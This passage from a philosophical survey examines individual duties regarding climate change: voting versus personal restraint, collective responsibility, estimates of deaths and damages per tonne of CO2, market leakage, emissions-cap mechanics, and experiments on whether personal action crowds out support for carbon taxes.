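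The calculation also assumes that the voter knows which candidate is better. If she picks the better one with probability *q*, the expected benefit falls to (2*q* − 1) × $500, because a mistaken vote does as much harm as a correct one does good. If she is right six times in ten, her vote is worth $100, and if she is guessing, it is worth nothing.

Freiman stresses how much work it takes to choose well. In a 2009 poll he cites, just 24 per cent of Americans knew what cap-and-trade was, and more respondents thought it regulated Wall Street than emissions. Voters also tend to interpret evidence to fit their existing politics. Maltais replies that information about climate change is easy to find and that ignorance is often self-serving. He is probably right when one party has a climate policy and the other has none, but it is harder to judge whether a carbon tax would work better than a subsidy.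 Suppose that ten hours of reading would raise a voter's chance of being right from one half to eight in ten. Her vote would then be worth $300, or $30 for each hour of reading. That might be a good use of her time, though she could perhaps do more good with it elsewhere.

Freiman also argues, following Mark Budolfson, that people may secure a noticeable benefit for themselves even at a minute risk of serious harm to others. A pilot may fly a helicopter for fun despite a tiny chance that she will crash into a school assembly. In the same way, a voter may spend the weekend on the beach with her family instead of studying the candidates. But the number of people at risk matters as well as the probability of harm. A one in 60 million chance of killing 300 children amounts to 1/200,000 of an expected death, while the same chance of harming 300 million people amounts to five expected victims.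 Freiman adds that nobody has to buy a lottery ticket for an environmental charity instead of a pack of gum. However, a lottery ticket usually costs more than its expected prize, so the charity would be better off with the cash, whereas the expected benefit of a vote may well outweigh the time and effort it takes.

If Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this defence of voting, he must also accept that a tiny chance of doing harm is a reason not to drive, because the defence treats a tiny chance of doing good as a reason to vote. He can still point out that nobody can cast a missing vote after the polls close, whereas other people's emissions would soon cross almost any threshold that the driver avoided. But this difference probably doesn't reduce the expected harm of a drive to zero, as argued in earlier sections. If so, the choice between politics and restraint depends on how much good each does relative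 to the sacrifice it requires.

Marches are harder to assess than votes. No particular number of marchers decides anything, and polls don't provide a probability to use in the calculation, so a person who joins a march has to guess how much its size will matter.

### Leaving the group that does the harm

Other critics accept that the responsibility is collective and conclude that people must cut their own emissions. Cripps argues that people who have never organised can be "weakly" collectively responsible for a harm. They must have been able to foresee that their acts would together cause the harm and that enough others were doing the same, and they must have been able to avoid it without a comparable sacrifice. For climate change, the group is those who emit more than the amount that everyone could emit without making it worse. Cripps infers that the members have a duty to organise and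 stop the harm, so each should promote collective action.

Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, accepts this account of who is responsible but thinks the primary duty is to leave the group. In her example, ten strangers in a subway car hold straps. They discover that their combined weight is tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck, although each strap adds too little to notice. Clearly they should let go, and Placani thinks this would still be true if there were a billion of them. Since the group is nothing more than its members, nobody else could stop doing the harm.

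In Cripps's own example, a dam has broken above a crowded valley. Bystanders could rescue victims one at a time or join together to mend the dam, and she thinks they should mend it. Placani replies that emitters are not bystanders. If the people beside the dam were also tearing pieces out of it, each of them should first stop doing so.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that campaigning makes one's own emissions irrelevant, but it doesn't show that leaving the group always comes first. Suppose that one of a billion straphangers can reach an alarm that releases the rope, but only if she keeps hold of her strap. She should hold on and pull the alarm. If there is no alarm and the rope would be just as tight without her, she can ask what good letting go would do the victim. Placani answers that she would no longer be part of what creates the harm. This raises again the last section's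 dispute about whether taking part matters in itself.

An example from Budolfson seems to support the political view. A crowd is stampeding and will kill more and more people. Anyone who stops running will be trampled, but everyone in the crowd has a button, and the stampede will end peacefully once more than half of them have pressed it. Budolfson says each person should press the button but needn't stop running. Freiman objects that the example leaves out the odds that one press will be decisive, and adds that pressing a button takes a second while casting an informed vote takes hours.

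The main difference between the stampede and the subway car is how much a person loses by stopping. She can let go of a strap and lose almost nothing, but standing still in a stampede would kill her. Emissions can resemble either case. Placani limits the duty to luxury emissions, which people don't need to secure their basic rights, though she admits that the line is blurry. A drive for fun is like holding the strap, and heating the only home one can afford is more like running with the crowd. Cripps could accept much of this, since she also asks people to cut their own carbon footprints.

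### Restraint while governments delay

Kahn argues for both duties and tries to say when each applies. She asks which moral rules people could reasonably reject, assuming, realistically, that some will break any rule. In one of her examples, twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. As Kahn reads Parfit, only the twenty would have to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. But the gas will form if even one of them continues, and it seems unfair that the other seventy don't have to do anything. She prefers a rule based on Nefsky's conditions for helping, under which all ninety should stop as long as the deaths are possible but not certain. Full compliance in any one of the three groups could then prevent the deaths.

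This rule is demanding, so Kahn allows exceptions. For example, a city might keep petrol cars out of its centre to protect people with asthma but exempt disabled drivers. Even with exceptions, people who hold back on their own can't be sure that enough others will join them. She therefore thinks their main long-term duty is what she calls collectivisation, working with others to set up, reform and maintain institutions that can reliably prevent the harm. This may involve joining a party, protesting or founding a new organisation, depending on what is needed and what other people are doing. Kahn prefers this to Young's shared responsibility because it requires each person to take steps that respond to what others do, so nobody is judged by an outcome they can't produce alone.

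The duty of restraint applies when serious harm is close, political action will probably come too late, and restraint could still help prevent the harm. Once effective institutions are in place, people only have to follow the rules and make sure the institutions keep working. Until then, the duty of restraint could conflict with the political duty if private restraint weakened support for a law. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments.

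Kahn thinks the slowness of governments makes restraint more urgent, while Maltais thinks it removes the main reason for any demanding restraint. The reply to Johnson's argument about the commons also applies to Maltais. Warming is a matter of degree, so restraint might reduce it even if governments never keep to a safe budget. But Kahn's argument is about which rules would protect people if most of them complied, and it is less clear what the rule achieves when only a few people follow it.

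## How much one person's restraint changes emissions and harm

How much good a person does by leaving the car at home depends on how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does and how much of the fuel she saves is never burned. Estimates of these quantities matter to anyone who thinks that the strength of a person's reason to act depends on what the act is likely to achieve, though they can't show whether taking part in a harmful practice is wrong in itself.

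### Deaths per tonne

John Nolt published the best-known philosophical estimate in 2011. As Kawall (2011) describes it in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt calculated that an average American born in 1960 has a share of about one two-billionth of all the greenhouse gas that will have contributed to climate change by 2040. If climate change kills or seriously harms two billion people over the next thousand years, her share of the harm is one person. If there are four billion victims, her share is two people, which is the figure in a passage from Nolt that *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)* quotes.

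Kawall objects that a small share of a great harm may not harm anyone. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and splitting the dose among two billion people. Splitting it would probably hurt nobody, although by Nolt's arithmetic the two options are equally bad.

This is a good objection to dividing up the total, the mistake Parfit illustrated with his trapped miners. But the people in Kawall's example have no other poison in their bodies, whereas the atmosphere already holds everyone else's emissions. Suppose instead that each of the two billion has already swallowed some unknown amount, equally likely to be anything up to a lethal dose. Each extra drop then has a one in two billion chance of killing the person who drinks it, so the expected number of deaths is one. We therefore need to know what an additional tonne does, given what other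 people emit.

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimates this directly. He took DICE, an established model of the economy and the climate, and added a curve showing how the world's death rate changes with temperature, which he fitted to three large studies. The deaths that an extra tonne causes in a given year are then

(rise in the death rate per degree of warming) × (warming caused by the tonne) × (deaths that would have happened anyway).

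Each tonne emitted in 2020 would cause a total of 0.000226 deaths from 2020 to 2100, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. At that rate, the 1,276 tonnes an average American emits in a lifetime would cause 0.29 deaths.

In Bressler's model, deaths rise faster as the world warms. Climate change kills about 100,000 people a year until warming reaches 2°C, and over four million a year at 4°C. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 therefore cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050 and forty between 2096 and 2100. This estimate assumes high emissions and 4.1°C of warming by 2100. If governments held warming to 2.4°C, it would take 9,318 tonnes to cause one death.

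It follows that one person's emissions do more harm when other people fail to cut theirs. This is a problem for philosophers such as Johnson and Maltais, who think that restraint loses much of its point if nobody else joins in. On these figures, other people's inaction roughly doubles the good that one person's sacrifice does, though it may also make it unfair to ask her for that sacrifice.

In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) finds that policy has an even larger effect. He estimates, very tentatively, that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world's response to climate change is very weak, and by about half a year if it is moderately strong. If these figures cover a lifetime of emissions, the higher one matches Bressler's 0.29 deaths, provided each death shortens the victim's life by about 22 years.

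Bressler's figure is very uncertain. His low estimate is negative, at minus 0.000171 deaths per tonne, presumably because warming also prevents deaths from cold. His high estimate is 0.000678, three times the central one. If we gave all three estimates equal weight, the expected harm would still be 0.000244 deaths per tonne, slightly more than the central estimate. He counts only deaths from heat and cold. According to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, he accepts that his figure could "be a vast underestimate", since it leaves out storms, floods, crop failures, infectious diseases and wars.

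*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) uses a newer model that covers 184 countries and counts deaths until 2300. The new estimate is one death per 7,309 tonnes emitted if people become less vulnerable to heat as their incomes grow, and one per 2,542 tonnes if they don't. Half of the deaths come more than a century after the emission. Low- and lower-middle-income countries account for 83 per cent of the deaths, and Europe for 2 per cent.

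Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, proposes as a rule of thumb that burning a thousand tonnes of carbon, which emits about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, causes one death. He reasons that people will have burned roughly a trillion tonnes of carbon by the time the world has warmed by 2°C, and that this will cause about a billion early deaths over one or two centuries, with a range from 300 million to three billion. His figure is close to Bressler's partly by coincidence, because Parncutt divides a total, as Nolt does, and his total includes deaths from hunger, disease and violence.

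Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms (0.0089 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. At Bressler's 2021 figure of 0.000226 deaths per tonne, that is about two expected deaths for every million gallons burned. The other estimates give similar results.

| Estimate | Tonnes of CO2 per death | Expected deaths per million gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 2021, 4.1°C of warming | 4,434 | 2.0 |
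| Bressler, 2021, 2.4°C of warming | 9,318 | 1.0 |
| Bressler, 2025, rising incomes protect people | 7,309 | 1.2 |
| Bressler, 2025, people stay as vulnerable as now | 2,542 | 3.5 |
| Parncutt | about 3,700 | 2.4 |

Someone who burns a gallon of gasoline on a pleasure drive every Sunday for fifty years emits about 23 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By Bressler's 2021 estimate, that is like taking a 1-in-190 chance of killing somebody.

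These estimates can't prove that a single gallon does any harm. Bressler's curve is smooth, so in his model any addition, however small, causes some fraction of a death. If the arguments for expected harm succeed, the estimates show only how large that harm is.

### What the harm is worth

Weighing the pleasure of a drive against its harm requires comparing pleasures with deaths. Economists make this comparison in money, using the social cost of carbon. Venkatesh cites Broome's estimate that the expected harm of a drive in an SUV is one dollar, which sounds like a small price for an afternoon's fun. The estimate depends heavily on how one values the lives of people far away.

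When Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to the DICE climate-economy model in 2021, the social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258 a tonne. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* estimates the cost of deaths alone at $36.6 a tonne if emissions stay high and $17.1 if they are moderate. Bressler explains that an earlier version of that study put a lower value on the deaths of people in poorer countries and people with fewer years left to live. Valuing all lives equally raised that version's estimate from about $38 to $149.

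In his 2025 paper, Bressler keeps the physical damage the same and changes only how he values it. Valuing a life in proportion to the average income of the country where the person dies, the method the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, gives $237 a tonne. Valuing every life at the global average gives $380. A third method, which counts a dollar as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, gives $3,567. Also giving extra weight to the well-being of the worst off raises the figure to $11,839. In the same model, switching between two well-known economists' views on how much the future matters changes the figure by only a factor of four.

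The harm from a gallon of petrol is therefore about $2 by the agency's method, $32 with income weighting and $105 with extra weight for the worst off. A utilitarian judging an American's Sunday drive should probably use the $32 figure, because it means that the gallon does as much harm, in expectation, as taking $32 from an average American. That loss can be compared directly with what the drive is worth to someone with that income. Many people would pay more than $2 on top of the petrol for a pleasant drive, but far fewer would pay $32. Whether the drive is permissible may thus depend on how we weight harms by income, an ethical choice that hardly comes up in the debate about thresholds.

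Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, link damage to particular emitters by combining climate models with estimates of how temperature affects economic output. They find that a tonne emitted in 1990 did $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 (range $500 to $5,700) by 2100. One long-haul flight a year for the past decade will cause about $25,000 in future damage by 2100, or $2,500 a flight. They also estimate that US emissions since 1990 have done $500 billion of damage in India. Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026) reports their caution that these estimates don't determine what emitters owe, which is a moral and legal question.

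The figure for flights is much higher than most people would guess, and there are reasons to treat it with caution. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) criticises a 2015 model by Burke and others for overstating the harm to hot countries and understating the harm to cold ones. The criticism concerns an earlier study that used the model, so it applies to the 2026 estimates only as far as they share the same faults. Like that study, they infer damage from the relationship between temperature and economic output.

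Other research suggests that many estimates are too low because they omit some harms. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) reports that researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added $46.2 a ton for harm to the oceans, bringing their total to $97.2. *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) finds that current models also leave out the effects of climate change on air pollution, and recommends starting with wildfire smoke and ozone.

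Burke and colleagues also find that removing carbon from the air does less to limit the damage the longer one waits, which bears on offsetting. A driver who pays for a tree the day after a trip may not have cancelled the trip's expected harm if the tree takes thirty years to absorb the carbon.

### How much of a saved gallon stays unburned

The calculations so far assume that when one person saves a gallon of petrol, total consumption falls by a gallon. But when she buys less petrol, its price falls very slightly, and other people buy slightly more. Economists call the part of her saving that others offset "leakage".

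Suppose that, for each cent the price falls, producers cut their output by *s* gallons and other buyers purchase *d* more. If one driver buys a gallon less, the price must fall until output matches purchases again. Call this fall *x* cents. Output drops by *sx* gallons, and total purchases drop by the gallon she saved minus the *dx* that others add, so

*sx* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(*s* + *d*).

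Output therefore falls by *s*/(*s* + *d*) gallons. Economists usually describe these responses as elasticities, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by one per cent. Since supply and demand start from the same price and quantity, we can write the result as

fall in output per gallon saved = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

treating the demand elasticity as a positive number. If the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, output falls by 1/1.5, or two-thirds of a gallon. Other people burn the remaining third. The expected harm that the driver prevents then falls from two deaths in a million to about 1.3. If we swap the two elasticities, only a third of her saving survives.

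If people will burn all the fossil fuel there is anyway, as in Venkatesh's case, the supply elasticity is zero and her saving achieves nothing except perhaps some delay. If producers would supply any amount at the current price, total consumption falls by the full amount she saves. The real elasticity probably depends on how long we wait. An oil company will keep pumping from a well it has already drilled even if the price drops a little, but over the years a lower price makes it less likely to drill the next one.

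The formula assumes a competitive market, but oil-producing countries sometimes agree to restrict output to keep the price up. If they responded to lower demand in that way, the driver's restraint would reduce emissions by more than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out what she does instead. If she spends the petrol money on a steak, the steak's emissions may cancel part of the reduction.

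Venkatesh thinks that when leakage shrinks the benefit of cutting emissions, consequentialists may have to accept that a person loses more by cutting than the cut is worth, even if it would be best for everyone to cut back. Whether that happens depends on how large the harm and the leakage are. Leakage of a third lowers the harm of a gallon from $32 to $21, which is still more than most people would pay for a short drive. Leakage would matter more to someone whose estimate of the harm was already close to the value of the trip.

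### Savings under an emissions cap

The cap-and-trade schemes described in the first section can cause complete leakage if the government fixes the number of permits and firms use all of them. The supply of permits then doesn't respond to their price, so the supply elasticity is zero and one person's restraint produces no net reduction in emissions.

The European Union's scheme covers power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe, but not petrol for cars, for which the EU has planned a separate scheme. So the worry applies to a European who gives up a flight to Rome, but the effect of her Sunday drive still depends on the oil market.

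The EU's cap is also not completely fixed. Since 2019, the EU has run a reserve that holds permits back from auction when firms have too many left over. Under rules adopted in 2023, if the surplus exceeds 1,096 million permits, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of that number over the following year. If the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million. The EU then cancels any permits the reserve holds above 400 million.

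Suppose the traveller's cancelled flight leaves one permit unused while the surplus is above the upper limit. The reserve takes in an extra 0.24 of a permit in the first year, then 24 per cent of the remaining 0.76 in the second, and so on. If the surplus stays that high for five years, about three-quarters of the permit ends up in the reserve, and the EU cancels that share if the reserve is over its own limit. If the surplus is between the lower and upper limits, the reserve takes in the whole permit at once. If the surplus is below 833 million, the reserve takes in nothing, and another firm can use the permit.

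The benefit also depends on when people fly less. If firms expect people to fly less in future, they expect permits to be cheap later and have less reason to save them now. They may then emit more today, which shrinks the surplus and reduces the number of permits the EU cancels. Lawmakers could also change the rules to keep surplus permits instead of cancelling them, and most of the benefit would then disappear.

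Venkatesh notes that some environmentalists buy permits and retire them. This works well under a fixed cap, where each retired permit prevents a tonne of emissions. But when the reserve is taking in permits, retiring one shrinks the surplus, so the EU cancels fewer permits of its own. Ordinary restraint tends to work best in the opposite case, when the reserve is taking in permits.

### Buffers in the supply chain

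In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) makes the strongest challenge to Kagan's chicken calculation. He argues that we usually know too much about supply chains to assume, as Kagan does, that a shopper's purchase is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds.

He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for years, and prints 20,000 each month because they are so cheap to make. His neighbour burns the unsold shirts in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so crossing that threshold would lead to 5,000 more shirts. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt in expectation, it would need a one in 5,000 chance of crossing the threshold. The real chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 and fall in Richard's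 usual range nineteen months in twenty, a purchase leads, in expectation, to less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt.

That number assumes that sales follow a bell curve. If there is instead a one in a hundred chance that the shirts become a craze, and in that case any sales figure between 10,000 and 30,000 is equally likely, the expected effect of a purchase is 0.0025 shirts. This is tens of thousands of times higher, though still far below one. So Budolfson is right about Richard, but anyone who claims that an effect is practically zero has to be very sure about the probability of unlikely events.

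He thinks meat works in much the same way. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that goes out of date, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. He says these buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. Even if a purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly respond. They decide how many animals to raise mainly based on their land, their finances and the cost of feed, and those who graze cattle on government land tend to raise as many as their permits allow.

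However, a shop that throws away five per cent of its chickens will eventually order fewer if its sales fall, because otherwise it would throw away more each week than before. Richard can ignore unsold stock because his shirts cost almost nothing, but a supermarket loses money on every bird it can't sell. Spare stock may absorb one missed purchase, but it is less likely to absorb a lasting change of habit. The shopper also rarely knows how much spare stock there is or how close the manager is to changing the order.

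The argument about ranchers has a different weakness. If ranchers really ignored price, even a million new vegetarians would have little effect on the number of cattle, so the problem would not be that one person is too small to matter. If ranchers ignore a one-cent change in price but respond to a ten-dollar change, some of the cents in between must affect what they do. A shopper who doesn't know which ones is in the situation Kagan describes.

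A defender of the expected-harm argument can also compare the size of the buffer with the number of people who would change their habits if morality required it. If the buffer would absorb all their changes, they would achieve nothing even together, and a moral theory isn't at fault for telling each of them that they needn't change. If the buffer is too small for that, they can't all be confident that it will absorb their changes. This is a good reply to the charge that consequentialism defeats itself, but it doesn't show that one person's effect is close to the average, because that person may have good evidence that most of those who could change won't.

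Buffers are less relevant to emissions than to meat. Budolfson argues that switching off the lights at home has practically no effect on how much electricity power stations produce, because the change is too small for them to detect. But a grid stores little electricity, so generators have to match total demand from moment to moment, and that total includes each household's use. With petrol, the emissions come from the driver's own exhaust. The oil company doesn't throw away a gallon she doesn't buy, but sells it to someone else or eventually produces less, so the effect of her restraint on total emissions depends on leakage.

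In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson grants that cutting one's emissions has a very small effect on the atmosphere, but argues that a small effect may not justify a large sacrifice. In his example, an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. Each person who travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it delays the end by a thousandth of a second, but too few people will go to stop the asteroid. Budolfson thinks nobody has to give up one of their last weeks with their family to make the trip.

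Most people would agree, but a thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to about three months of human life, far more than the week the traveller loses. The benefit seems worthless because nobody could notice or use a thousandth of a second, which makes the case like Drops of Water. Climate change is different if it causes some people to die early. Budolfson also says his argument doesn't excuse wasteful emissions, which people can avoid without a significant sacrifice. So it gives more support to someone who refuses to give up her job to cut emissions than to the Sunday driver.

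### The range of answers

The table's estimates of deaths differ by a factor of about 3.5. If between a third and all of a saving remains after leakage, leaving gasoline unburned prevents an expected 0.3 to 3.5 deaths per million gallons. Bressler's low estimate would make this benefit negative, and the damage he leaves out could make it much higher. The benefit could also be close to zero under a strict cap, or if producers would sell the same amount of oil at any price.

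How the harm is valued makes an even bigger difference. At the original DICE model's $37 a ton, the harm from a gallon is worth 33 cents. The estimate that gives extra weight to the worst off is $105 a gallon, about three hundred times as much. Better evidence about deaths explains part of that gap, but Bressler's four methods all value the same physical damage, and their results still differ by a factor of fifty.

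For an average American's lifetime emissions, the same range is about a twentieth of a death to half a death. Nobody could prevent all of that harm by cutting their own emissions, since even a careful person needs heating, food and usually a job in an economy that runs on fossil fuel. Kawall points out that an American who tried to live with almost no emissions might suffer as much as the people she was trying to protect. He suggests having one fewer child, which would prevent a line of forty descendants over forty generations. But this reasoning counts emissions those descendants might never produce if the world stops burning fossil fuel, and it leaves out whatever would be good about their lives.

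Even 33 cents counts against emissions that benefit nobody, such as those from an engine left running in an empty car. A drive that gives someone real pleasure is harder to condemn on the lower figures, and a flight to visit a sick parent might be justified even on some of the higher ones.

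## Whether personal restraint helps or hinders climate policy

The figures so far leave out any effect of personal restraint on governments. Suppose a household cuts its emissions by a tonne of carbon dioxide a year, but its members then feel they have done enough and stop supporting a carbon tax. The climate could be worse off, because a tax would cut everyone's emissions. Or the household's example might win over the neighbours and make its members more persuasive when they campaign for the tax. Which of these happens matters to anyone asking whether holding individuals responsible gives a society better results, and to anyone who thinks a person's first duty is political.

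### BP and the carbon footprint

In the early 2000s the oil company BP began advertising itself with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, the total greenhouse gas that one person's way of life produces, and offered a calculator that nearly 300,000 people used in 2004. The climate scientist Michael Mann argues that BP and its allies turned to this message when they could no longer credibly dispute the science, and that they wanted people to see climate change as a matter of personal conduct rather than regulation.

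Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes found similar language at ExxonMobil. In 2021 they compared 180 of the company's documents on climate change, including internal papers, scientific articles and paid editorials in the *New York Times*. In the editorials, the company wrote a lot about consumers' demand for energy. Supran and Oreskes interpret this as a way of portraying customers as responsible, and compare it to how the tobacco industry blamed smokers.

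Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, use Mann's account to criticise their own field, behavioural science. They had long looked for ways to help individuals eat better, save more and use less energy, an approach they call the "i-frame", for individual. In the "s-frame", policymakers instead change the system of rules, taxes and institutions. Much of Chater and Loewenstein's earlier work concerned nudges, such as electricity bills that compare a household's use with its neighbours'. Nudges change how people encounter a choice but leave them free to choose otherwise.

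Chater and Loewenstein now think that nudges achieve little. Two American "nudge units" ran 126 trials on 23 million people, with an average effect of 1.4 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for the nudges reported in academic journals. Even a successful nudge can have little effect on emissions. When Swiss electricity customers were put on a more expensive green tariff by default, over 85 per cent of individuals stayed on it for years. But they point out that this mostly reallocates existing green electricity, much as other drivers burn part of the petrol that one driver saves.

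Chater and Loewenstein worry more that a focus on individuals draws support away from laws. One reason they give is that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, so the more a driver bears, the less is left for BP. Philosophers have good grounds to reject this reasoning. When several people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, none of them is less to blame because the others are pushing too. But Chater and Loewenstein are describing how people do reason, and a society that holds individuals responsible has to allow for that.

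BP's advertising is weak evidence that carbon footprints distract people from politics. It suggests that BP's managers expected to gain from talking about footprints, but they may only have wanted to look green, and companies often pay for campaigns that don't work. BP's interest in the idea also doesn't make its calculator's figures wrong.

Several behavioural scientists published replies. In *The real world of policymaking*, Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, accepts that powerful groups often resist desirable change, but argues that Chater and Loewenstein neglect trade-offs and reasonable disagreement about what to do. Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, argues that the two frames are unhelpful and that Chater and Loewenstein ignore politics, since policies require laws and regulations. Bright, Parry and Thoma, in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in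 Behavioural Public Policy*, consider that influence a system-level problem in its own right.

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, agree that individual and systemic measures should work together, and that nudges sometimes increase support for stronger policies. They also say that the distraction they describe is not one of the main causes of slow progress on climate change. They still claim that policymakers "overbuy" nudges in the hope of avoiding harder decisions. Sunstein, who worked in the White House, says he has never seen this happen, while Chater and Loewenstein say other senior policymakers have told them of cases. These recollections are weak evidence for either side, so the experiments matter more.

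### Experiments on support for a carbon tax

Psychologists say that private action "crowds out" a policy when taking the action, or being offered the chance to, reduces people's support for the policy. Chater and Loewenstein's main evidence for this effect is a series of experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019.

In the first, they asked 201 people online to imagine that they were policymakers. Half could either introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. The other half could also introduce a nudge, which would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and could choose either policy, both or neither. In the first group, 70 per cent supported the tax, compared with 55 per cent in the second. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points.

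A second experiment, with 800 people, gave smaller differences. Support fell from 72 to 63 per cent when the description of the tax was mild, and from 46 to 38 per cent when it emphasised the cost of heating and transport. Neither drop was statistically significant. But in a third experiment, with 802 people, support fell from 45 to 26 per cent. Some of these participants considered a nudge towards saving for retirement instead, and their support for the carbon tax was 44 per cent whether or not they could choose the nudge. This suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once.

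The effect also appeared in people with policy expertise. Among graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, 76 per cent supported the tax if they considered it first and 59 per cent if they considered the nudge first.

Overconfidence in the nudge probably accounts for much of the crowding out. Participants in most of the experiments rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, 70 per cent of people who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge first. But when the researchers explained to people who considered the nudge first that it would reduce emissions only slightly, 72 per cent supported the tax.

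However, nobody in these experiments gave anything up. The participants chose between policies that they only imagined having the power to introduce. The results are a warning to a government that offers voters a painless measure alongside a tax, but they are weaker evidence about someone who stops going for Sunday drives.

Seth Werfel's research in Japan deals more directly with personal restraint. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national campaign to save electricity. Roughly four years later, Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half read about the campaign and ticked off the ways they had saved energy. The others either read the description without a checklist or read nothing about the campaign.

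Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that people who filled in a checklist of actions were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax, regardless of their political ideology. They were also more likely to say that individuals' actions mattered more than the government's. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, but ticking a box to say that recycling was important made people 15 per cent less likely to support the tax. This effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel attributes the loss of support to a perception that people have already made sufficient progress.

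Werfel randomly assigned who got a checklist, not who saved energy. The two halves of his sample had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity years earlier, so the difference in support must come from listing the savings rather than from making them. When he sent checklists to about 200 people who had previously answered without one, support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. But those people had chosen to save more energy and may have differed from the others in other ways. His results are therefore a better argument against congratulating people on their restraint than against restraint itself. Werfel says it would be "way too strong" to apply them to someone who lives an environmentally conscious life and campaigns for government action.

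Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown's *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found a similar effect in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some of the 1,846 owners of small rural properties in the survey first read about how important it is for individuals to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this reduced their support for climate policy in farming. Here too, the researchers did not test whether taking such action has the same effect.

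### Spillover across many studies

A few striking experiments can mislead, especially if journals prefer striking results. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 estimates from 22 studies. Spillover is the effect of one environmentally friendly action on a person's other actions or opinions. It is positive if someone who starts saving energy at home also begins to save water, and negative if she feels entitled to waste it.

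The combined effect on people's intentions to do something else for the environment was positive, at 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 57 per cent of it. But the effects on what people did (−0.03) and on their support for policies (−0.01) were close to zero. Larger positive and negative effects may cancel out in these averages. Maki and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when the two actions were similar and when the researchers appealed to people's own concern for the environment.

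Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated this analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 participants, and published their plan before they began. They found weak evidence that there is no spillover on intentions, though any effect is probably small and positive, at about 0.15. They found strong evidence that there is no spillover on behaviour, with an estimate of 0.01. They did not estimate the effect on policy support, so Maki and colleagues' figure of −0.01 remains more relevant to the dispute about laws.

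Chater and Loewenstein count the 2019 meta-analysis as evidence for their view because its estimate for policy support is negative. In their reply to critics, they describe the studies they reviewed as "all showing large and highly statistically significant crowd-out effects". That isn't true of an effect of −0.01 or of the second carbon tax experiment. The evidence better supports their claims that crowding out can happen and that telling people the truth about small measures prevents it.

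In a later paper, *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber report that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. They found a reduction only when the policy description put the costs on individuals rather than industry. This fits the earlier experiments fairly well, because Hagmann and his colleagues described a tax on companies and individuals, and Werfel asked about a tax increase.

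In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) uses such findings to advise governments and charities. Raimi, who worked on the 2019 meta-analysis, thinks that crowding out is often small and usually avoidable. She recommends asking people for a few specific actions that do a lot of good, such as insulating an attic, and telling them that a carbon tax would do more. She also recommends choosing actions that people see as related to the policy. In one experiment, promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature reserve. Asking people to act for the sake of the environment can increase their support for environmental policies, while asking them to act to save money sometimes reduces it.

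Under Raimi's advice to be honest about small effects, campaigners who want to protect support for a tax would have to tell people that their own restraint does little. The inefficacy objection starts from the same claim. Raimi points out that in the carbon tax experiments, people who learned how little the nudge would achieve supported it as much as before. But supporting a nudge requires no sacrifice, and someone wondering whether to give up a flight to Rome might take the same information as a reason to go.

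### How much crowding out it would take

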